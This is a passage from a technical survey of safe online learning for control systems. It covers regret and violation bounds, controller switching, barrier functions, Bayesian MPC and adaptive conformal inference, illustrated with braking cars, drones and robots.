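With smooth readings, the midpoint learner's expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is at most 21. After 20 mistakes, the interval containing θ is shorter than one millionth. A smooth reading falls in it with a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of further mistakes is less than one. *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) introduced this approach and showed that even exponentially small noise makes such problems learnable.

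The general result uses the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of readings that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can put a single reading on either side, but no threshold brakes at 0.3 but not at 0.6. The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension can differ so much because the VC dimension is defined on a set of readings chosen beforehand, whereas in a Littlestone tree the next reading depends on the answers so far.

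Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that for VC dimension d and σ-smooth readings the regret is of order

√(T × d × ln(T/(dσ)))

up to smaller terms. With T = 10,000, d = 1 and σ = 0.01 this is about 370, ignoring constants. The bound holds even if the adversary adapts its distribution to everything that has happened so far, which matters in control because the next reading depends on earlier inputs. It also requires no perfect rule.

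The bound has two practical weaknesses. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, note that the algorithm behind it first builds a list of representative rules whose size grows exponentially with d. Their own algorithms are faster but have more regret when σ is small. The learner must also know the base distribution that defines smoothness, which was uniform above. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, shows that without this knowledge the best possible regret is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms, or about 1,000 in the example. For some classes, part of this extra regret is unavoidable even if one rule is always right, and Blanchard's lower bound comes to about 83 expected mistakes for d = 1.

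### Wrong decisions and violations

These bounds limit the number of wrong decisions, which can differ from the number of violations. Braking unnecessarily is a mistake, but the car stays in the safe set. Failing to brake when necessary is also a mistake, and it may cause no violations if the car brakes hard at the next step, or many if it can no longer stop.

The midpoint learner makes at most six mistakes, but all six may be missed brakings. If each missed braking leads to at most m steps outside the safe set, there are at most 6m violations. Another learner avoids all of these violations by braking at every reading not yet known to be harmless. With the margin of 0.01, each needless braking raises the level known to be harmless by more than 0.01, so this learner brakes needlessly at most 99 times and never misses a necessary braking. Minimising mistakes is therefore the wrong objective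 if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Caution also limits the learner's feedback. Once the car has braked, nobody observes whether it would have crossed the line without braking, so the learner needs some way to work this out.

### When one controller inherits another's state

The expert bounds assume that each controller's loss does not depend on what the learner did before. This is false in a continuous run, because each controller starts from the state the previous one left.

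Suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.1 and a bad controller has driven the state to 40. The learner switches to a good controller that halves the state at every step. The state is then 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 before it returns to the safe set, so five violations caused by the bad controller are counted against the good one. A learner that selects controllers by these counts may drop the good controller.

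Switching can also do damage when every controller is good. Let the state be a pair (p, q). Under controller A the next state is (2q, 0), and under controller B it is (0, 2p). Without disturbances, either controller alone brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the learner starts at (1, 0) and alternates, beginning with B, the states are

(0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8), (16, 0)

and they keep growing. Both controllers have a violation count close to 0 on their own, while the learner's count grows forever. If the learner kept each controller for at least two steps, the state would return to (0, 0) each time.

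The learner therefore needs each controller's violation count from a separate run of that controller, as in the regret definition of Hazan and colleagues. If the system can be reset, each episode starts afresh and the bounds for separate episodes apply directly. An aircraft in flight or a power grid cannot be reset, so the learner must either compute the missing runs with a model or make sure that the effects of old choices fade.

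### Replaying the disturbances through a model

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) takes the first of these approaches for nonlinear systems with known dynamics. As in the linear case, the learner recovers the effect of each disturbance and replays it in a simulated run of every candidate controller. It must also see each step's cost function after that step.

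In some nonlinear systems, the learner cannot recover the disturbance's effect. If the disturbance is the wetness of the road, and this matters only while the car is braking, the learner can't infer it from a step without braking, so it can't replay that step for a controller that would have braked. Replay also requires that the disturbances not react to the learner. If another driver slows down because the car did, that driver would have behaved differently under a controller that didn't slow the car.

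Exponential weights then works as before, except that drawing a new controller at every step would cause too many switches. Nakamura and colleagues replace the current controller only if its probability has fallen, and the chance of replacement equals the fractional drop. At every step, each controller is still in use with the probability that exponential weights assigns it. For losses between 0 and 1, the chance of a switch is at most η/4 per step, so in the example with T = 10,000 and N = 100 the learner expects at most 152 switches. A separate rule makes the learner keep each controller for a minimum time, so that the state stays bounded whatever the random draws are. If every candidate keeps the size of the state after t steps to at most 2 × 0.9^t times its starting size, plus a constant, the minimum is seven steps.

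The regret is of order √(T ln N), the same as for separate episodes. But the theorem requires that a small change in the state cause only a small change in the loss, and the indicator loss does not satisfy this condition. After a switch, the real state approaches the simulated one without reaching it. If the simulated state sits exactly on the boundary of the safe set, the real state can stay slightly outside for the rest of the run, so a single switch can cause an unlimited number of violations.

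A margin solves this too. Let the simulated runs count a violation whenever the state is less than ε inside the boundary. A real violation that the simulation misses is then possible only while the two states differ by more than ε, or while the minimum time delays a switch. If this adds at most m violations per switch, the total cost of switching is at most m × ηT/4. Adding this to the bound for exponential weights and choosing the best η gives an expected excess of at most

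√(T × ln N × (1 + 2m)/2)

For m = 10 this is about 695, compared with 152 for separate episodes. The comparator is also weaker, because every step on which it comes within ε of the boundary counts toward its loss.

### Learning without a model or resets

*Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) considers a harder problem, in which the dynamics are unknown, the learner observes only the cost it incurs, and some of the candidate controllers make the system unstable. The paper uses *policy regret*, which compares the learner's cost with the cost that the best stabilising candidate would have incurred on its own trajectory.

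An obvious idea is to run Exp3 but keep each controller for a batch of τ steps, so that the effects of the previous one can fade. The regret then has two parts. Leftover effects at the start of each batch cost about T/τ in total, and learning from T/τ batches costs about √(NTτ). The two are equal when τ = (T/N)^(1/3), which gives:

regret of order N^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For T = 10,000 and N = 100 this is about 2,150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

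Batches alone do not work when some candidate controllers are unstable. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with one stabilising controller and two unstable ones, the state grew exponentially. Once the state is very large, even the stabilising controller looks bad for a whole batch. With two stabilising controllers out of three, the state still had large spikes, because an unstable controller can look harmless during a short batch that starts from a small state.

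The algorithm adds a test for destabilising controllers. Under a stabilising controller, the state stays below a known limit that depends on its size at the start of the batch and shrinks over time. The learner permanently removes any candidate under which the state exceeds this limit. This gives the same T^(2/3) regret plus a term that is exponential in the number of destabilising candidates but doesn't grow with T. The term is exponential because the learner may try all the destabilising candidates in a row, and each one multiplies the size of the state.

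This term would be much smaller for the violation count. Suppose ten bad controllers each triple the state once, from 1 to 59,049, and a good one then halves it at every step. Ignoring disturbances, the system is outside |x| ≤ 1.1 for only 25 steps. But Li and colleagues' theorem also requires costs that change gradually with the state, so it does not bound regret for the indicator loss.

In tests on a simulated flying robot with 81 candidate controllers, the method did worse at first than an older method that keeps the first stabilising controller it finds, because the older method explored less. The older method's regret then grew linearly, since the first stabilising controller was usually not the best one. *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2024) extends this work to systems that change a limited number of times, by resetting the weights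 after each change.

The learner can also try to discount the effect of the inherited state when it evaluates each controller. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) does this for linear systems whose state the learner cannot observe directly. Each candidate controller comes with a model, and one of the models is correct. The learner uses the first few measurements of an episode to estimate its initial state, predicts the remaining measurements from the candidate's model and checks the prediction error. A large state left over from an earlier controller then no longer counts against a good one, but an unstable controller can still be detected because it amplifies new noise.

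The method finds the matching controller in on the order of N × log² N steps, while an earlier version needed N². For N = 100, these are roughly 2,100 and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. The learner then commits to one controller, so the regret from exploring doesn't grow with T. The guarantee requires that the list include the correct model and that the candidates behave differently enough to be distinguished from the data.

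## Random disturbances: expected violations and the chance of any violation

The finite bounds of Ho and colleagues depend on a known limit on the size of the disturbance. Engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian noise, which has no such limit, so a disturbance will eventually push even a perfectly controlled system out of its safe set. A guarantee must therefore bound either the expected number of violations or the probability that a run has any.

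### Why the count keeps growing

Suppose the disturbance in the one-dimensional example is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation one third, and the safe set is still |x| ≤ 1.1. The controller that knows a cancels the dynamics, so the next state equals the disturbance. That state is outside the safe set when the disturbance is more than 3.3 standard deviations from 0, which has probability just under 0.001. No other controller does better, because aiming for a state other than 0 would raise the risk at the nearer edge by more than it would lower the risk at the other edge.

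If the probability of a violation is 0.001 at each step, the expected number of violations over 10,000 steps is 10. The disturbances are independent, so the probability of a run with no violations is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. In an infinite run, violations continue forever with probability 1, so no learner can have a finite violation bound.

With random disturbances, the comparator also violates the constraints. Suppose it does so once every 1,000 steps on average, and the regret is at most √T. At T = 10,000, the learner's expected number of violations is at most 110, of which 10 are the comparator's. At T = 100 million, it is at most 110,000, of which 100,000 are the comparator's. In the long run, nearly all the violations come from the noise rather than from learning.

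Violation counts also vary between runs. The best controller has between 4 and 16 violations in about 96% of 10,000-step runs, so a single run with 15 violations is weak evidence that a controller is worse than the best one.

### Expected count and the chance of any violation

Let N be the violation count of a run. The indicator of the event N ≥ 1 is 0 if N is 0 and 1 otherwise, so it never exceeds N. Taking expectations gives:

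probability of any violation ≤ expected violation count

The probability of any violation during a run is at most the expected number of violations. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if violations at different steps are correlated. The expected number equals that probability multiplied by the average number of violations in the runs that have at least one.

| Pattern of violations | Expected count | Chance of any violation |
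|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent steps, each with probability 0.001 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| One run in a hundred spends 1,000 steps outside, the others none | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 independent steps, each with probability 0.000005 | 0.05 | 0.049 |

A bound on the probability of any violation gives only a weak bound on the expected number of violations. If the probability is at most δ, the expected count is at most δT, because a run that leaves the safe set may be outside it at all T steps. With δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the expected count could be as high as 500.

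The expected number of violations is the better measure when each one causes a little wear. If the first violation destroys the machine, only the chance of any violation matters.

With Gaussian noise, a controller needs little extra room to make a whole run safe. By the union bound, the chance of any violation in 10,000 steps stays below 0.05 if the probability per step is below 0.000005, which is 200 times smaller than 0.001. Because the tails are so thin, the edge of the safe set only has to be 4.57 standard deviations away instead of 3.3, or 5.45 for a million steps.

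### Using the indicator as the cost

One way to bound the expected count is to use the indicator loss as the cost in a general regret theorem. Many such theorems exclude it because they require costs that change gradually with the state. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, prove one without this requirement. They study the *kernelised nonlinear regulator*, a system of the form

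x(h+1) = W·φ(x(h), u(h)) + noise

Here φ is a known list of functions of the state and input, called *features*, and W is an unknown matrix. The features can be nonlinear and even discontinuous. The noise is Gaussian with known variance and independent between steps. The system runs for T episodes of H steps, and every episode starts from the same state.

The cost must be non-negative, and the total cost of an episode must have a bounded mean square under every policy. The paper's examples are task costs, but the indicator loss also meets both conditions, since it is never negative and an episode has at most H violations. The safe set may change between episodes if the learner is given the new set before it chooses a policy.

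The algorithm, LC³, does the following in each episode:

1. It fits W to all past transitions by regularised least squares and computes a confidence region around the estimate.
2. It searches over all policies and all models in the region for the pair with the lowest predicted cost.
3. It runs that policy for the whole episode.

With the indicator loss, the learner therefore runs the policy that would have the fewest expected violations if the most favourable plausible model were true. The proof depends on this optimism because, if the region of plausible models contains the true one, the predicted count is no higher than the best policy's expected count. The learner's excess over the best policy is then at most the gap between the true and predicted expected counts of the policy it runs, and only model error can cause that gap. If the gap is large, the episode provides data that shrink the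 region.

The proof also needs a small model error to cause only a small error in the expected count, even though the loss itself jumps. The noise ensures this. Two models whose predictions of the next state are a distance d apart give two overlapping Gaussian distributions. For any non-negative function of the next state, such as the expected number of violations still to come, the true expectation exceeds the predicted one by at most

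√(mean square of the function) × min(d/σ, 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 1/3, suppose a model error moves the mean of the next state from 0 to 0.1. The violation probability rises from about 0.001 to 0.0015. The formula allows an increase of up to 0.012, which is loose but shrinks to 0 with the error.

With less noise, a given model error matters more, but the learner can also estimate W more accurately. These effects nearly cancel, and the final regret bound depends on σ only through a logarithm.

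### How large the regret can be

For d bounded features and a state with n coordinates, where d + n is at least H, Kakade and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

√(d(d + n)H³T)

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, n = 4 and H = 10, this is about 37,000 extra violations in 10,000 episodes, which contain only 100,000 steps. After a million episodes it is about 370,000 in 10 million steps, or 3.7%. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. The bound shows that the learner's violation rate approaches the best policy's, but it doesn't show that this happens quickly.

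They also prove a bound that improves when the best policy has a low cost. It requires the root mean square of an episode's cost to be at most α times its mean, under every policy. A count between 0 and H has a mean square of at most H times its mean, so the indicator loss meets this condition with α² = H/J*, where J* is the best policy's expected count per episode. This α multiplies the √T term by the square root of the best policy's violation rate. For a rate of 0.001, the term falls from 37,000 to about 1,200 after 10,000 episodes. But a second term, proportional to α and growing only logarithmically with T, is then several hundred thousand, so this bound is better only after millions of episodes.

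An expected regret bound can also hold when a few learning runs are disastrous, provided that many others are good. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) modifies the proof to obtain a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that no episode's cost exceeds a fixed amount. For the indicator loss, this amount is H. The modified bound limits regret with high probability, but a run without violations may still be unlikely.

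The learner doesn't need a safe controller to start with, and it may violate safety at nearly every step in early episodes. Its initial confidence region can be any set that contains the true model. The learner does need the right features, a reset after every episode, and a way to carry out the search in step 2. That search is NP-hard in general, so the theorem assumes a solver exists.

Kakade and colleagues tested a variant that draws a model at random instead of searching for the most favourable one, and they measured task reward instead of violations. With randomly generated features, the variant ranked first or second among 11 methods on five of six benchmark tasks. It came seventh on the sixth, which involves a hopping robot whose contacts with the ground these features describe poorly.

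If the indicator is the only cost, the learner has no incentive to perform a task. A designer can add a task cost and multiply the indicator by a weight, and the theorem still applies. However, the regret bound then covers only the weighted sum, so a lower task cost can offset additional violations. For example, if the task cost is fuel use and the weight is 10, a learner that uses 100 fewer units of fuel than the best policy can have ten more violations than that policy and still have zero regret.

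### Inferring unsafe episodes from regret

If the penalty is large enough, better task performance cannot offset an unsafe episode. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, use this idea in cautious Bayesian MPC, whose count of unsafe episodes was given earlier. *Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to plan a sequence of inputs, applies the first input, and plans again at the next step. The Bayesian version starts with a prior distribution over the unknown parameters. Before each episode, the learner draws parameters from this distribution, updated with all past data, and plans as if they were true.

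The planner tries to keep a margin of at least ε. It may fall short of this, but it pays a penalty of at least p for each unit of shortfall. Suppose the reward at each step is between −R and R and an episode has H steps. The comparator is the same planner with the true parameters, and no controller can earn more than 2HR above it in reward. If the expected state leaves the safe set at some step, the expected shortfall there is more than ε, so the penalty is more than pε. With

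p ≥ (2HR + c)/ε

every unsafe episode therefore adds at least c to the regret, which gives, after rounding up:

number of unsafe episodes ≤ regret/c

For H = 50, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 10, the penalty must be at least 1,100. If the regret after 10,000 episodes is 2,000, at most 200 of them were unsafe.

For linear systems with linear constraints and suitable rewards, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove regret of order √T over T episodes, up to logarithms. The share of unsafe episodes then falls like 1/√T. Increasing c has a limited effect on this bound because it also raises p, and the regret bound grows roughly in proportion to p. The bound on unsafe episodes therefore depends on the ratio p/c. In the example, this ratio falls from 110 at c = 10 to 11 at c = 1,000, but never below 1/ε, which is 10. A guarantee on the number of violations needs a margin, as with the tightened constraints in online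 convex optimisation.

The constant in front of √T can be enormous. It includes a bound on how far apart two nearby trajectories can drift, which the proof obtains by multiplying a growth factor across the steps of an episode. In a 50-step episode, a growth factor of 1.1 compounds to about 107 by the last step, and a factor of 2 to more than 500 trillion.

An episode with many violations can also count as safe, because the definition uses only the expected state. If the expected state is 0.01 inside a boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the actual state has a 46% probability of being beyond that boundary. The theorem therefore bounds the number of episodes in which the expected state leaves the safe region, but not the number in which the actual state does.

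The theorem also requires the comparator's expected shortfall to be 0. Since a shortfall is never negative, the comparator must keep the full margin with probability 1. Taken literally, this rules out Gaussian noise, which the paper's numerical examples use.

The last step of the proof bounds the regret of the unsafe episodes by the total regret, which is valid only if the other episodes do not have negative regret. The comparator's planner ignores the noise and so isn't exactly optimal, and a learner with wrong parameters could occasionally do better. The regret is also averaged over the prior, so a system that is unlikely under the prior may have many more unsafe episodes.

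Cautious Bayesian MPC starts with a correct form for the model and a prior over its parameters, but no safe initial controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it on a simulated drone that had to find the most informative place to search without flying too low or too far. Over 100 experiments, they compared it with a planner that always uses the average of the current parameter distribution. Their method violated the constraints more in the early episodes because it explored more, but its regret stopped growing while the other planner's kept growing. In a simulated network of 100 cooling units, both methods kept every temperature within its limit, and cautious Bayesian MPC had almost 50% less regret.

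### A failure allowance that shrinks over time

Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound failures but do not measure regret on the task. Their agent has no model and receives only the binary failure signal. It trains a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. The training pushes these estimates upwards. Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimate is below a threshold. If it finds none in 100 tries, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The agent also limits how much its policy can change in one update.

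The designer sets an allowed failure probability for each update. If this probability stays at 0.03, as in the main experiments, it allows 300 failures in 10,000 episodes, and the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If it shrinks as 1/√t, with one episode per update, the total over 10,000 episodes is about 200 and grows as the square root of the number of episodes. Estimation errors add a similar amount. The error for a state and action is about 1/√n after n visits, so the errors over those visits sum to about 2√n. For S states and A actions, the theorem gives a total of order √(SAT) failures in T steps.

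This bound limits the failure count itself, so it can hold only if some policies have a failure probability close to 0. If noise makes even the best policy fail in 1% of episodes, no policy can meet an allowance of 1/√t after episode 10,000. From then on, the failure count grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

The proof also relies on counting visits to individual states and actions, so it requires finitely many of each, but the robots in the experiments have continuous states. Even if those states are divided into a coarse grid, the bound is weak. With 10,000 state-action pairs and a million steps, the bound is about 100,000 failures, while a million steps contain only 2,000 full episodes of 500 steps.

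The guarantee also requires the critic to overestimate the danger by enough to cancel the risk from changing the policy. In the worst case, with the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and update limit of 0.01, the average overestimate must exceed 28. The critic estimates probabilities, so it can overestimate by at most 1. The guarantee therefore depends on each update being far less risky than the worst case.

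In experiments on five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred even when the allowance was 0, because the critic was inaccurate at the start of training. The average failure rate fell below the allowance after about 500 episodes. The agent generally needs no safe starting policy, but on the hardest task, a walking four-legged robot, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

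### Keeping the whole run safe

A designer can instead require the whole run to be safe with high probability and measure regret only on the task cost. A lower task cost then can't compensate for violations. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022) take this approach in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, for systems similar to the kernelised nonlinear regulator. The learner is given an approximate model and has to learn a correction of the form W·φ(x, u).

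Their method uses a barrier function b, which is at least 0 inside the safe set and changes by at most L per unit of distance. For a run of H steps, a state with n coordinates and noise with a standard deviation of at most σ in each, the controller must choose an input that satisfies

b(predicted next state) − Lσ√(2n ln(Hn/δ)) ≥ (1 − η)·b(x)

η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the system may approach the boundary, and the subtracted term is a buffer against noise. At each step, the probability that a given coordinate of the noise is larger than s in size is at most exp(−s²/(2σ²)). The run has Hn such values, so by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, none is larger than σ√(2 ln(Hn/δ)) in size. In that case the noise cannot exceed the buffer, and b at the next state is at least (1 − η)·b(x), which is never negative, so the system stays in the safe set for the whole run.

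In effect, the method treats Gaussian noise as a bounded disturbance whose limit depends on the length of the run. For one coordinate, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, the limit is 4.94σ. With probability at least 95%, every disturbance in the run stays within this limit. If the safe set leaves enough room, the finite bounds of Ho and colleagues, computed with this limit, then hold for that run. The limit rises to 5.80σ for a million steps and grows without bound as the run gets longer.

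In the one-dimensional example, with b(x) = 1.1 − |x| and σ = 1/3, the buffer for 10,000 steps is 1.65. The margin can be at most 1.1, so no controller can satisfy the condition. The noise would need a standard deviation below about 0.22. Computing the Gaussian tail exactly, instead of using the simpler formula, raises this limit only slightly, to about 0.24.

### The initial model and its errors

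Because the learner doesn't know W, it cannot check the barrier condition exactly. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that it has data from before the run, and that these data are good enough for every model in its initial confidence region to predict the next state to within a small error e, at every state and input. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, since the initial model could otherwise be arbitrarily bad. They also assume that a barrier function valid for the approximate model is valid for the real system.

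The controller then satisfies the barrier condition for one of the models in the region. Each step can lower the barrier value b by up to about Le, while the condition removes a fraction η of any shortfall. With probability at least 1 − δ, b therefore never falls below about −Le/η. For L = 1, e = 0.01 and η = 0.5, b can fall to about −0.02, which is outside the safe set. The violations are small, but their count could equal the number of steps. A designer who wants no violations has to move the boundary inwards from b = 0 to b = 0.02.

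The comparator is the best policy that satisfies the barrier condition with known dynamics. Luo and colleagues combine the condition with optimistic exploration and prove a regret bound on the task cost against this comparator. They tested the method in simulation on a wheeled robot and an inverted pendulum. Because the comparator must keep the same buffer against noise as the learner, the regret does not include the increase in task cost caused by the buffer. Requiring more certainty makes both the learner and the comparator more cautious, so low regret doesn't imply good performance on the task.

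The safety probability δ also applies to one episode at a time. With δ = 0.05, a learner that runs 100 episodes may have five unsafe ones on average. To keep the chance of any violation across the 100 episodes below 0.05, δ has to be 0.0005. For episodes of 100 steps and one coordinate, this increases the buffer from 3.90σ to 4.94σ.

### What caution costs in a linear system

The one-dimensional linear example, with a quadratic cost, shows how a safety requirement affects regret. Let σ be 0.1. The task is to hold the state at 1, with cost (x − 1)² at each step, and the safe set is still |x| ≤ 1.1. A controller that aims near the upper edge only has to guard against noise in one direction, so aiming 4.42 standard deviations below that edge is enough to stay in the safe set for 10,000 steps with probability 95%. A controller that knows a can therefore aim no higher than 1.1 − 4.42 × 0.1 = 0.658.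 Its expected cost at that target is about 0.127 per step, or 1,270 over the run.

A learner knows a only approximately, so it has to aim lower. After t steps near this state, its prediction of the next state has a standard error of about 0.1/√t. If it allows for four standard errors, it aims 0.4/√t below 0.658. Lowering the target by a small amount e adds about 0.684e + e² to the cost of a step. Over 10,000 steps the added cost totals about 56, or 4% of the comparator's cost, and this total grows like √T.

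Without the safety limit, the controller would aim at 1, where the cost is lowest, and an error of e would add only e². The total would then grow only like ln T. The √T term appears because the safety limit keeps the comparator at a point where the cost is still sloping, so a small extra margin of caution raises the cost roughly in proportion to its size.

The learner also has to be safe before it has any data. Suppose its initial guess for a is wrong by at most Δ, and it tries to bring the state to 0. The error can then move the next state by up to 1.1Δ towards one edge, and the learner has to leave another 0.442 for the noise. The total stays within 1.1 only if Δ is at most about 0.6. A learner with a less accurate guess might still stay safe if it narrows down a before the state gets close to the edge, but this calculation does not guarantee it.

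## Holding the violation rate at a chosen target

The safety condition of Luo and colleagues depends on an approximate model and a known noise level. A controller that has neither can regulate its errors by feedback, becoming more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each step without one. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this method in 2021 under the name *adaptive conformal inference*. They designed it for forecasting, where an error is a wrong prediction, so a controller that uses it needs some link between wrong predictions and safety violations.

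### A buffer that responds to errors

*Conformal prediction* gives each of a model's forecasts a *prediction set*, such as an interval around a predicted temperature, that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. The adaptive version resizes the set as results come in.

In control, the forecast can be the margin at the next step. Suppose a car follows another vehicle and predicts its margin before each action. The *score* S(t) is how far the prediction was above the real margin, in metres, or 0 if the prediction was not too high. The car keeps a buffer q(t) and chooses an action only if its predicted margin is at least q(t). A *miss* is a step at which the score exceeds the buffer:

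err(t) = 1 if S(t) > q(t), and err(t) = 0 otherwise

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, give the update for a target miss rate α and a step size η:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (err(t) − α)

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the buffer grows by 0.045 metres after a miss and shrinks by 0.005 metres after any other step. So one miss offsets nine steps without a miss. If misses are more frequent than this, the buffer grows until they become rarer.

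At any time, the buffer equals its starting value plus η times the number of misses so far minus the number the target rate allows. Control engineers call this *integral control* because the correction depends on the accumulated error.

### Why the miss rate approaches the target

Adding up the updates over T steps cancels all the intermediate buffers:

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × (number of misses − αT)

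Suppose the scores are always between 0 and D. If the buffer is above D, a miss is impossible and the buffer shrinks. If it is below 0, a miss is certain and the buffer grows. A buffer that starts between −ηα and D + η(1 − α) therefore stays there. This range has width D + η, so dividing by ηT gives:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (D + η)/(ηT)

For D = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the gap between the miss rate and its target is at most 0.0021, so a run with a target of 0.1 has between 979 and 1,021 misses. The proof requires no assumption about how the scores arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the buffer.

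A larger step size tightens the bound but can make the buffer useless. With η = 10, the gap between the miss rate and its target is at most 0.00011. But one miss then adds 9 metres to the buffer, which stays above D for about eight steps regardless of the data. The miss rate is almost exactly on target, but the car makes little use of its predictions.

### Gradient descent on the pinball loss

The update is also an online learning algorithm for a convex loss, the *pinball loss*:

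pinball loss = max{(1 − α)(S(t) − q), α(q − S(t))}

For α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 when the buffer is 1 metre too small and 0.1 when it is 1 metre too large. The fixed buffer with the lowest total loss is the 90% *quantile* of the scores, a value that about 90% of them do not exceed.

The slope of this loss is α − 1 when the buffer is smaller than the score and α when it is larger. In both cases the slope equals α − err(t), so the update is a step of size η down the slope. This slope depends on the value of the indicator loss, which has no useful slope of its own.

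Bhatnagar and colleagues explain that the standard analysis gives regret of order D²/η + ηT in pinball loss. For D = 1 and T = 10,000, this is about 520 at η = 0.05 and about 200 at η = 0.01, ignoring constants. The smaller step size lowers the regret bound but weakens the bound on the miss rate from 0.0021 to 0.0101.

### Correct coverage with high regret, and the reverse

*Coverage* is the share of steps without a miss. A learner can meet a coverage target exactly without using any data. Bhatnagar and colleagues consider a learner whose prediction set contains everything in 90% of steps and practically nothing in the other 10%. In the car example, this means using the full buffer D on nine steps out of ten and no buffer on the tenth.

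Suppose every score is 0.5, and the learner uses no buffer on 10% of steps and the full buffer of 1 on the rest. It misses only when it has no buffer, so its miss rate is exactly the target of 0.1. It incurs a pinball loss of 0.05 on each step with the full buffer and 0.45 on each step without one, for a total of 900 over 10,000 steps. A constant buffer of 0.5 has zero loss, so the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of steps T even though it meets the target.

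A learner can also have low regret but the wrong coverage. If every score is still 0.5 and the learner always uses a buffer of 0.4999, it misses at every step, but its regret after 10,000 steps is only 0.9. The pinball loss depends on the size of the shortfall, so it has the same weakness as cumulative violation when shortfalls can be arbitrarily small.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) restores the link between regret and the miss rate by using a different loss. For α = 0.1, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a hit, plus a term that favours small sets and vanishes over a long run. A set that contains every possible value never misses, so, apart from the size term, each miss adds 0.72 to the learner's regret against that set. Sublinear regret therefore pushes the miss rate below any positive target.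 The learner sees the true value only when its set contains that value, but after a miss it can still infer that every smaller set would also have missed.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) instead defines regret as the sum over all steps of the absolute gap between the target coverage and the probability of coverage given the past. The learner that alternates between full and empty sets has a gap of 0.1 at nine steps out of ten and 0.9 at the other, so its regret over 10,000 steps is 1,800. With this definition, sublinear regret does imply correct average coverage, because gaps in opposite directions can't cancel.

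### Limiting both frequency and severity

When the predicted margin is at least q, every violation is a miss, because a negative real margin means the prediction was too high by more than q. The violation rate is therefore at most the miss rate. Some misses are safe, such as when the car predicts a margin of 5 metres and ends up with 3.

In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to systems with unknown, changing dynamics. Their indicator records failed predictions, but it also bounds real exits from the safe set. The score is the absolute prediction error, so a prediction that is much too pessimistic also counts as a miss. Instead of updating the buffer directly, the controller updates a quantile level and sets the buffer to that quantile of recent scores. The level runs from 0 to 1, so D is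 1 whatever the units of the score.

Wu and colleagues object that the standard update responds in the same way to a graze and a catastrophe. They replace err(t) in the update with

err(t) × (1 + β × c(t))

where c(t) is the severity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is a weight. The telescoping argument still works, and the average of this new loss converges to α. Since every violation is a miss, this gives, in the long run:

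violation rate + β × average severity ≤ α

The violation rate is therefore at most α and the average severity at most α/β, the two bounds that Wu and colleagues state. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, a violation of maximum severity uses the whole allowance for 1,010 steps.

The simulations covered an oscillator, a pendulum, a car on a hill and a six-dimensional weather-like model. Each run had 10,000 steps, and the task rewarded the controller for leaving the safe set. In one excerpt from the oscillator, the standard method had ten violations and the cost-aware method had one. The results for the car on a hill come from a single random seed. Lower is better in every column of the table, and the task cost is in thousandths.

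| Method | Target α | Violation rate | Average severity | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware method has far fewer and milder violations, but the comparison is not like for like because the extra penalty makes the method more cautious overall. The standard method with a target of 0.01 does better on all three measures than the cost-aware method with a target of 0.1. In this test, a designer could have achieved the improvement without measuring severity, by choosing a stricter target. The cost-aware method still has a theoretical advantage, since the standard method gives no separate bound on average severity.

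### Deciding when a safety filter should intervene

A *safety filter* monitors a task controller's actions and switches to a more cautious policy when an action looks dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) studies filters that work from camera images. A neural network estimates a *safety value*, roughly the smallest margin the system will have from now on if the cautious policy takes over. A positive value means the system should be able to stay safe, so the states with positive estimates approximate the viability kernel.

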